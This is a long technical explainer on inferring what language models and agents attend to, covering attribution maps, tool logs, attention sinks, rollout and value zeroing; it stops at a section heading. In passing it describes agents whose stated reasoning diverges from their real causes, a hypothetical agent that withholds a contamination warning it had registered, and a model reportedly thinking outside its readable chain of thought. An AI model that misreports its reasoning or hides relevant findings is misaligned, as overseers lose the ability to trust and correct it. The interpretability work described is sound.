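# Inferring what an AI model attends to from attribution maps and tool-use traces

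## What is being inferred, and from which signals

Attribution maps and tool-use traces are two kinds of evidence about which information an AI model attended to when it produced an output. An attribution map is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to that output. A tool-use trace, or tool log, lists the outside programs the model called, the requests it sent and the results it received. Researchers use both to study how models work, and people who oversee AI systems use them to investigate failures. For example, if a coding assistant deletes the wrong folder, its owner may want to know whether the warning in the project's instructions influenced its action.

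Neither an attribution map nor a tool-use trace is enough on its own to establish what a model attended to. "The model attended to the warning" can mean at least three different things about the model's computation, and each requires different evidence.

### How a language model produces text

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one version, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

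A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer reads the current vector and adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Gaperon, the open model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

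Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on every position separately, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. The attention part consists of many units running in parallel, the attention heads. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the closer the match, the more of the corresponding value it copies. Queries and keys thus set where a head gathers information, while values set what it moves, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) puts the division of labour. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the weight that token *i* gives to token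 *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* is a query, *k* a key and *d* the length of those vectors. This fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1: scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each share is an attention weight. The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the sum by one more matrix and writes the result into the residual stream of token *i*. Since the shares must add up to 1, a head that finds no good match still has to place its weight somewhere, often on the first token of the input (an attention sink).

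After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model's software then samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Attention heads can use information only from their own and earlier positions, so only the final position can draw on the entire input. This makes it a natural place to start the analysis.

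### From a model to an agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a model joined to software that carries out some of what the model writes. In an example from *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model requests a tool named get_weather, the developer's program runs it and returns "20°C, sunny", and the model uses that result to write its answer. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents such a run as a trajectory $(s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, s_T)$, in which the agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, receives an observation *o* and moves to the next state.

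A tool result enters the model's input as more tokens. After forty steps, the input may hold the developer's instructions, the definitions of a dozen tools, the user's request, forty tool results and much of the model's own earlier text. If we treat each of these labelled stretches as a segment, asking whether an agent attended to a tool result is the same kind of question as asking whether a chatbot attended to the second paragraph of a letter.

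### Three meanings of "the model attended to X"

The claim can mean that attention weight went to X, which is a statement about particular heads at a particular token. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads in each would have 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens, so the claim is incomplete until someone names the heads or a way of averaging over them. An attention weight also gives only the share of a value vector that a head uses. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, weights alone leave out the size of the vectors, and a large share of a tiny vector adds very little to the head's output.

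It can also mean that the output relied on X. Reliance is how much the output would change if someone removed or altered X. This definition doesn't refer to what happens inside the network, and it doesn't imply that X was a good reason for the output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, separates influence from support because a tool output can sway a decision without justifying it.

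It can also mean that the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, represented X. Represented content is whatever those activations encode at a given moment, whether or not it affects or appears in the output. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, which is why Chaduvula and colleagues class probing among methods that are typically correlational.

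A hypothetical example shows how much the three can differ. A chemist asks an agent for the boiling point of ethanol at normal pressure. The agent opens a data sheet that gives 78 °C and a memo warning that water has got into the ethanol in the store room, then answers "78 °C". Anyone reading the tool log would conclude that the agent looked the number up.

The chemist then changes the figure in the data sheet to 87 °C and runs the agent again. The answer is still 78 °C, and it stays the same when the sheet is deleted. The model had learned the figure in training and answered from memory, so the output did not rely on the data sheet. The model may well have put attention weight on the sheet anyway. Several heads could have given more than half their weight to the figure in the sheet as the model answered, but what they copied was too weak to change the next token.

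The memo, by contrast, received almost no weight from the attention heads at the point of answering, and deleting it doesn't change the answer. But a probe on the activations at the end of the memo shows that the model encoded the contamination. The model left this out of its answer, though the chemist would probably have wanted to know about it.

Replacing "ethanol" in the question with "methanol" changes the answer to 65 °C, so the output relied heavily on that word. The attention weight from the final token to "ethanol" could still be small if heads in earlier layers had already copied the word's content to a later position, perhaps the question mark, and the final token attended to that position instead.

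### Which signal bears on which meaning

An investigator usually has some mixture of four signals: attention weights, attribution maps, tool logs and the model's own statements.

| Signal | Attention weight on X | Reliance on X | X represented in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Direct measurement | A hint | A hint |
| Attribution map | Little, unless the method uses the weights | An estimate, open to testing | Little |
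| Tool log | Nothing | Shows what could have mattered | Shows what entered the input |
| The model's statements | Nothing | A self-report | Evidence when X appears in them, little when it does not |

Attribution maps are used to estimate how much a model relies on each part of its input. The simplest method removes one token and records how much the probability of the output falls. Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each number in the input changes slightly. Gradients may not predict the effect of a larger change that an investigator cares about, such as removing a whole file.

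A tool log is most conclusive when something is absent from it. If the agent never opened a file, and nothing else put the file's contents into the input, the agent cannot have relon that file in that run. When the agent did open a file, determining whether it used the contents requires further comparison.

The model's statements include its answer and any chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that these reasoning traces are self-reported and can diverge from the actual causes of an agent's behaviour, especially where tool results or memory updates dominate later decisions. They propose comparing each stated intention with the logged action, tool output and change of state. This catches an agent that says it will do one thing and does another, but it would not catch the laboratory agent writing "according to the data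 sheet, ethanol boils at 78 °C", since the agent did open the sheet and the sheet does give that figure.

None of the four measures represented content directly. For that, an investigator needs the activations.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its usual terms for judging explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, an attribution map that highlighted the figure in the chemist's data sheet would seem plausible to almost everyone but would be unfaithful.

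Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An unconvincing explanation might at least put the judge on guard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up from the same year, defines plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

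An explanation can help people work better without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights misdescribe the model every time. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality, and human labels of which words ought to matter, from any test of faithfulness, because people can only compare the explanation with what they would have expected the model to do.

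They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. It would be more useful to report how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes this graded view, and also requires that any check be able to refute the explanation as well as confirm it. Editing the data sheet was such a check, because the answer could have changed to 87 °C.

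### Who can see which signal

Access depends mostly on whether the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can record every attention weight and activation, compute gradients, and change internal values to see how the output changes. They can also read the raw chain of thought. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return this text unless a request excludes it, and notes that its own hosted models do not offer this.

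Outsiders use closed models through an API, which accepts and returns text, so they cannot obtain attention weights or activations. Developers normally do have a tool log, because their own software runs many of the tools. The three largest providers differ slightly in how much of the model's reasoning they return, but as of late 2026 none of them returns the raw chain of thought from its hosted flagship models.

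Anthropic returns at most a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a different model. Its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, omit the summary unless the developer asks for it. Some of these models also write short progress updates between tool calls on what they have just found and what they will do next, and these too reach the developer as summaries. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens of its hosted models and reports only how many there were. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide, *Reasoning models*, describes an optional summary. Google attaches an encrypted record to each step of reasoning and, if the developer requests it, a summary, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which lists these steps in order alongside the tool calls. Such summaries are two steps removed from the computation, because they condense a text that was itself only the model's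 account of what it was doing. That text may also cover less than it used to. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that Astra does more of its thinking outside the readable chain of thought than earlier models did.

Output probabilities are also becoming unavailable. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, whenever reasoning is on. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, so an outsider can no longer remove a sentence from the input and measure a small drop in the probability of the answer.

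The remaining way to test whether a model relied on something in a file is to change the file, run the agent again and compare the answers. This works on any model that accepts text. But models sample their tokens at random, and both OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let users adjust the temperature setting, which controls that randomness, on their leading models. Because two runs on identical files can differ, a single changed answer proves little, and an investigator has to run each version many times to find out whether the edit made the difference.

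## Measuring where attention weight goes

With an open-weight model, an investigator can record the attention weights. Suppose the owner of the coding assistant that deleted the wrong folder wants to know how much weight went to the warning in the project's instructions. The number depends on which token's attention they measure, which heads they include, and how they add up the weights over a whole sentence. It also depends on how they treat the first token of the input, which receives a very large share of the weight in many heads whatever the text is about.

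### From single weights to a segment's share

The formula in the previous section gives one weight at a time, but software computes all of a head's weights together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the calculation for the Llama family of open-weight models as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

where each row of *Q* is one token's query and each row of *K* is one token's key. *M*, the causal mask, adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, which brings that token's weight to exactly zero. Row *i* of *A* then holds the weights that token *i* gives to itself and to everything before it, and the row adds up to 1.

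To get from there to a segment *S*, such as the warning, we add up the weights on all its tokens and average over the set *T* of tokens doing the attending. For head *h* in layer *ℓ*, this gives

$$w_{\ell h}(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, build their attribution method on this quantity. It lies between 0 and 1, and if the segments cover the whole input without overlapping, their shares add up to 1. For a model with *L* layers of *H* heads, the plain average over all heads is

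$$\bar{w}(S) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_{\ell h}(S)$$

Long segments get more weight simply because they have more tokens. In an input of 10,000 tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly would give 0.2 to a 2,000-token file and 0.002 to a 20-token warning. If the file gets 0.2 and the warning gets 0.02, the warning has ten times the weight an even spread would give it, even though its total is only a tenth of the file's. It's best to report both a segment's total weight and the ratio of that total to what an even spread would give it.

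A measurement that someone else could check and repeat goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the output token to explain, the segments and the heads before looking at any weights.
2. Run the model on the exact input it had at the time, including the formatting tokens that users don't see, and record the rows of *A* for the chosen tokens.
3. Check that each row adds up to 1, and that multiplying the weights by the value vectors reproduces the head's real output.
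4. List the weight on the first token, and on any other attention sink, separately from the segments.
5. Give the results by head or by layer as well as the average.
6. Replace the segment with unrelated text of the same length and measure again. If its share hardly moves, the heads were probably responding to its position or format and not to its content.

### Which token is doing the attending

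A language model predicts each token from the position just before it. If the assistant's tool call begins with the name delete_folder, the attention weights that could directly affect the first token of that name are in the row of the token before it. The heads at the name's own position gather information for what comes next, probably the folder's path. A large weight from that position to the warning could have influenced the path, but it came too late to influence the choice of tool. These weights are easy to misread because software usually labels a row by the token the model has just read, not the one it is about to predict.

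Tool names often take up several tokens. If the alternative was delete_file, both names may start with the same token. The relevant row is then the one from which the model predicts the first token that differs.

The decision may also come much earlier. If the assistant wrote "I'll clear out the old data folder" before making the call, the row just before the call may put most of its weight on that sentence. The owner would then learn more from the attention weights used in generating the sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat tracing an answer back to the model's written reasoning as a separate task, called thought attribution. The owner could trace the tool call in two stages, first to a sentence of reasoning and then from that sentence to the input.

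Averaging attention weights over a whole response avoids having to choose a position, but it can hide strong attention from a single token. If one token gave the warning a weight of 0.6 and the other 49 gave it 0, the average would be 0.012.

### Which heads to count

Heads differ a great deal in what they attend to. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini, a small open-weight model, answered a question about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal using a report of an American football game. Head 4 in layer 19 gave large weights to 27, 21 and 25, the distances of the three field goals. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 gave large weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging the weights over all heads gave the highest score to what looks like an arbitrary token.

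AT2, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, multiplies each head's share by a coefficient before adding the shares up. They learned the coefficients by hiding a random half of the tokens in each of 2,000 training examples, 32 times per example, and recording how the probability of the response changed. This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but it only has to be done once per model. On new examples, AT2 did about as well as methods that hide parts of each new input dozens of times or more, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task at hand.

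AT2's score uses attention weights to estimate reliance, though, rather than measuring the weights themselves, and researchers have long disputed whether weights alone can support such estimates. Someone who only wants to know where the weight went could instead count the heads that give the segment more than a fixed share, say 0.3, and report which layers they are in.

### Attention sinks

In most language models, the segment containing the first token will appear to receive the most attention in nearly every comparison. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token frequently receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. It defines a sink as a token that receives very large weight but carries little information. Full stops and line breaks can also be sinks. In BERT,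 an older model that reads text in both directions, the sinks include the markers that open the input and separate its passages.

The usual explanation is that a head has to distribute its full weight among the tokens, even if all their scores are low, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Three tokens that all score −9 get a weight of 0.33 each, the same as if they all scored 9. But the head can copy very little by putting most of its weight on a token with a small value vector. The first token is convenient for this because every later token can attend to it.

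Counting the first token can change segment totals a lot. Suppose an attention head gives 70% of its weight to the first token, 6% to the rest of the developer's instructions, 18% to a tool result and 6% to the user's question. If the first token counts as part of the instructions, they appear to receive 76%. If it is excluded, the instructions receive 20% of the remaining weight, the tool result 60% and the question 20%.

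Researchers use several rules to decide what counts as a sink, and not all of them suit every input. Su and colleagues describe a rule that adds up the weight each token receives and flags any token whose total exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so the average total is also 1, and with that factor the rule can't flag anything in an input of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, instead count the heads that have a sink at the first token, meaning that the token's average weight over the first 64 positions is more than 0.3.

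### Where sinks come from

Sinks usually appear together with massive activations, which are a handful of values in the residual stream that grow to hundreds or thousands of times the usual size. These occur at only a few tokens, mostly the same ones that act as sinks. Several groups published accounts of the connection in 2026.

Sun and colleagues traced how attention sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward parts write huge values, called massive activations, into a few coordinates of the first token's vector, and these values stay in the residual stream until late layers cancel them. Before each attention part, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. The huge values dominate the first token's vector, so after rescaling it is almost the same whatever the token is. Its key is therefore nearly constant, and in many heads that key lies close to the queries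 of most other tokens. More than 98% of the items in each model's vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the start of the process to a single layer in each model they examined and found that sinks appear in the next layer.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute the first token's large share of attention to the fact that it can attend only to itself. At every later position, a head's output is an average of several value vectors, which evens out their differences. The first token's output isn't averaged, so it varies much more from one input to another. When Li and colleagues stopped a token at index 10 in Llama-2-7B from attending to anything before it, that token became a new sink. Artificially increasing the variance of its output had the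 same effect, but only making the output vector longer did not. This is good evidence for their explanation because both interventions created new sinks and the last test ruled out vector length, the most obvious alternative.

In that account, the variance leads to massive activations, which lead to the sink. Other experiments suggest that this is only one way a sink can form. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, changing one part of the design at a time. Adding a normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing the normalisation with a different function cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the share to 61.0%. During training, a sink receives correction signals (gradients) from all the tokens that attend to it, typically 10 to 100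 times the average for other early tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations develop because they dampen these signals. When the researchers weakened the signals directly, the massive activations shrank but the sinks remained.

Sinks also depend on model design and training choices unrelated to the text under study. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4.1% to 46.0% as the length of each head's vectors increased from 8 to 128. The share fell to 13.0% when training counted only the predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, so that the model was never trained to predict from a short context. A correction for sinks developed on one model therefore may not work on another.

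### Weighting by the size of the value vector

Weights leave out the size of the value vectors, so Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector. If *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output matrix has transformed it, the head's output at token *i* is the sum of the vectors *a*<sub>ij</sub>*f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>), and the contribution of token *j* is the length of its vector in that sum:

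$$\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

A small example shows how much this can change:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |

The first token has far more attention weight than the others but contributes the least. The token with a twentieth of the weight contributes the most.

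Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the separator marker received very large weights but had small value vectors. The larger the weight, the smaller the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so correcting for vector size matters most for markers and punctuation. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, though their weights were similar.

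A vector's length does not show its direction. Two contributions with lengths of 0.20 and 0.15 that point in opposite directions add up to a vector of length only 0.05. For a whole segment, it is therefore better to add the vectors of all its tokens first and then take the length of the sum. This length still describes only what one head adds to the residual stream. Later layers may amplify that contribution, cancel it or not use it.

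A short vector isn't necessarily unimportant either. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that take in video, sound and text together. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they removed heads that put most of their weight on sinks, one at a time. The score on a test of audio-visual hallucination rose by 1.36% without head 3 in layer 15 and fell by 3.91% without head 10 in layer 24, though the two heads had similar shares of their weight on the sink. These changes suggest that the heads affect the output, but they don't quite isolate the sink's effect, because removing a head also removes whatever it copied from other tokens.

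In a second, more direct experiment, Yoo and colleagues set only the largest number in the sink's key vector to zero. This vector is small, like the sink's value vector. Most of the attention to the sink disappeared, and accuracy on two sets of questions about videos fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. They suggest that the sink's small value vector also has a function. Because nearly every token attends to the sink, the value vector would shift all their outputs slightly in the same direction. If that's right, a sink can matter to how the model works even if the first token's meaning didn't influence the answer. That is a reason to list sinks separately instead of deleting them from the results.

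### Following weight through several layers

Each weight described so far connects two positions within one layer. In the chemist's question, information from the word "ethanol" could move to the question mark in one layer and then to the final token in a later layer, so no single layer's weights would show the whole route.

Attention rollout is a simple way to account for this. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights over the heads in each layer and treat the result as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another. Because each layer adds its output to what was already in the residual stream, they count half of every vector as passing straight through. The matrix for a layer with average weights *W* becomes

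$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector where it is. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers then gives each input token's share in each later vector.

Take two tokens and two layers. The first token can attend only to itself. The second token gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to the first token and itself in layer 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 in layer 2. With half passing straight through, these become 0.3 and 0.7 in layer 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 in layer 2. The calculation is

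$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.37 & 0.63\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token's share of the second token's final vector is 0.37, whereas looking only at layer 2 would give 0.2. The first token contributes by two paths. A share of 0.1 comes directly in layer 2, and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 arrived in layer 1 and was carried through layer 2. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths always gives the same result as multiplying the matrices, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows with a similar example.

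Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they compared each word's score with how much the model's prediction changed when they blanked that word out. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, when the task was to judge whether reviews were positive. For that test they compared the scores with gradients instead, and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

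Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each input token. It did slightly better in some layers, but the computation grows with the fourth power of the input's length, so it is hard to use on long documents. A later version, *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), can set the capacities from the weights multiplied by their gradients.

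Rollout ignores the size of the value vectors and everything the feed-forward blocks do, and averaging over heads hides their differences. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also a guess. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of each attention block's output came from other tokens and found considerably less than half in BERT-style models. If the layers in our example passed 80% straight through instead of 50%, the first token's share would be 0.16, not 0.37.

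Rollout is also biased towards the earliest tokens in models with a causal mask, the kind most people now use. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this, though they tested models without a mask. The first token attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If the second token gave the first a weight of 0.2 in each of 32 layers, rollout would credit the first token with 97% of the second token's final vector. Attention sinks make this bias worse, because the weights on the first token are often far larger than 0.2. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to, but this wouldn't remove the sinks.

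### Value zeroing

Another approach is to test what a token's value vector does within a layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which works as follows. To find out how much token *i* draws on token *j*, replace the value vector of *j* with zeros in every head of the layer and compute the layer's output at *i* again. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

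$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights in that layer don't change. Deleting the token from the input would change the remaining weights, and the investigator would be measuring a different attention pattern from the one in question. The comparison uses the output of the whole layer, so it also includes the feed-forward part and the residual connection, and the investigator doesn't have to guess how much each contributes.

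The tests used sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". With the verb hidden, BERT's raw attention weights identified the deciding word less well than random scores did, while value zeroing identified it better than the other methods across the layers. When combined over layers by rollout, value zeroing scores also agreed best with the effect of blanking words out, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for the original model and 0.31 for one trained further on the task. The correlations for raw weights were −0.10 and −0.07. The tests covered only models that read in both directions.

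*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes this method as computationally heavy because it needs many passes through the model. If an agent has a long input, its owner could save time by zeroing whole segments instead of single tokens, and only in the layers that matter.

### When the software does not keep the weights

Most software for running large models never stores the attention weights. Programs such as FlashAttention compute them in small blocks and discard each block after using it, because the full set would take up too much memory. For an input of 100,000 tokens, a model with 1,024 heads would compute about 5 trillion attention weights, or roughly 10 terabytes at two bytes each.

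A measurement needs only a few rows. One row in every head comes to about 100 million weights, or 200 megabytes. The investigator can run the model normally, save the vectors that enter attention at each layer, and recompute the needed rows from them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B and calculated their attributions in less than half the time of one ordinary pass through the model. The recomputation has to include every step the model applies to its queries and keys. In Llama models, these steps include a rotation that encodes each token's position. Leaving it out would give weights that look reasonable but are wrong, so the procedure above checks the weights against the head's real output.

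### Designs that change what a weight means

Some newer models multiply the output of each head by a gate, a number that the model computes from the current token's vector. A head with a weight of 0.6 on the warning and a gate of 0.01 passes on almost nothing, so the calculation has to include the gate. Gates also let a head contribute little without using a sink. When Sun and colleagues added one gate per head, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4%. With a separate gate for every number in the head's output, it fell to 4.5%. The models predicted text about as well as before.

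Other designs replace or modify the softmax. Sigmoid attention scores each token independently, so a row can add up to far more than 1, and a segment's sum is no longer a share of a fixed total. Li and colleagues found that sigmoid attention greatly reduced sinks in a small model, though the model learned more slowly. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, keep softmax but give each head a learned extra term in the denominator. Part of the weight can then go to no token, so the rows add up to less than 1 even when the measurement is correct.

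In sparse attention, a token may have no weight because it was left out of the attention calculation. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, first runs a quick scoring step over all earlier tokens and then applies ordinary attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. If the warning has a weight of zero, the owner needs to know whether it was among the 2,048, so the scores from the first step are worth recording.

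Linear attention goes further and removes the table of weights. The model keeps a running summary of fixed size, adds to it for each new token, and reads from it to retrieve earlier information. In the simplest versions, one can work out afterwards what weight each earlier token would have had. This is harder when the model also fades or overwrites parts of the summary as it processes new tokens. The weights may not behave like shares of a total either. In *ZeroS* (2026), a research proposal, they add up to zero, so some must be negative.

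Several open-weight models now mix these designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from late 2025, use linear attention in three out of every four layers and a form of full attention in the fourth. In such a model, every method above that relies on recorded weights covers only a quarter of the layers, and the warning's content could have passed through the others. An open-weight model's configuration file normally lists the type of each layer, so the owner can check this before measuring anything.

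## Whether attention weights explain an output

Most people who look at attention weights want to know whether a large weight on a word means that the word affected the output. Researchers have tested this since 2019 and still disagree about how far it is true.

Most of the early tests used recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced for nearly all language tasks. A recurrent network reads a text word by word, updating a running vector. The usual version in these tests, the BiLSTM, reads the text both forwards and backwards and produces one vector per word, which also carries information about the surrounding words. An attention layer then gives each vector a weight and passes their weighted average to a classifier. The numerical results from these models can't be assumed to hold for a transformer with a thousand heads. But a BiLSTM of this kind has only one set of attention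 weights, so researchers don't have to choose heads or layers, and some of the reasons its attention weights mislead also apply to transformers.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on BiLSTMs trained to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, answer questions, or predict whether one sentence follows from another.

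"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and the other is the change in the output when the word is left out. The paper ranks the words of each text by each measure and compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For IMDb film reviews, the average τ between weights and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on just over two thirds of pairs, where chance would give half. Across the classification tasks, the average τ with attention weights ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out.

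Jain and Wallace acknowledged that low values of τ could arise because most words in a text are irrelevant and their order is noise. But the same noise should have affected the other two rankings, which agreed with each other better, by more than 0.2 on average. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler model that processed each word separately before attention, τ for IMDb rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the BiLSTM lowers τ by mixing information from different words. In a BiLSTM, a large weight on "waste" applies to a vector that may contain information from the whole review.

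Jain and Wallace changed a model's attention weights to see whether its output would change. For one negative film review, the model put a large weight on "waste" and predicted a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found another set of weights that put a large weight on "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

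For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words in a discharge summary can almost settle that diagnosis, and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

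### Removing the items with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention weights an easier test, asking only whether a weight shows the importance of the vector it multiplies, whatever that vector contains. They took trained classifiers, set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and reran the final classification step. The classifiers sorted reviews from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb and questions from Yahoo Answers into five or ten classes. The main model attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, so zeroing a weight in the last layer removed a sentence.

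Removing the sentence with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two sentences had similar weights. But removing the top-weighted sentence changed the model's decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, even though the average text had between 4 and 16 sentences. Redundancy probably explains part of this. If three sentences of a question mention football, the model can still classify it as sport after losing any one of them. The removed sentence may still have contributed to the decision, so the low rate is partly due to a weakness of removing one item at a time.

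Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should change the decision with few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, meaning how quickly the model's confidence in its decision changed with each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the weight multiplied by the gradient often did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

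Some of their models skipped the sentence step and attended to hundreds of words at once. Those with a recurrent network underneath often kept their decision until a large share of the words were removed. That share was smaller when each word's vector could draw only on nearby words, and smaller still when it could draw on no other words. In that last case, attention weights ranked items about as well as gradients or better. This fits the result from Jain and Wallace's simpler model, though the two groups worked independently and used different tests.

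### Four tests in reply

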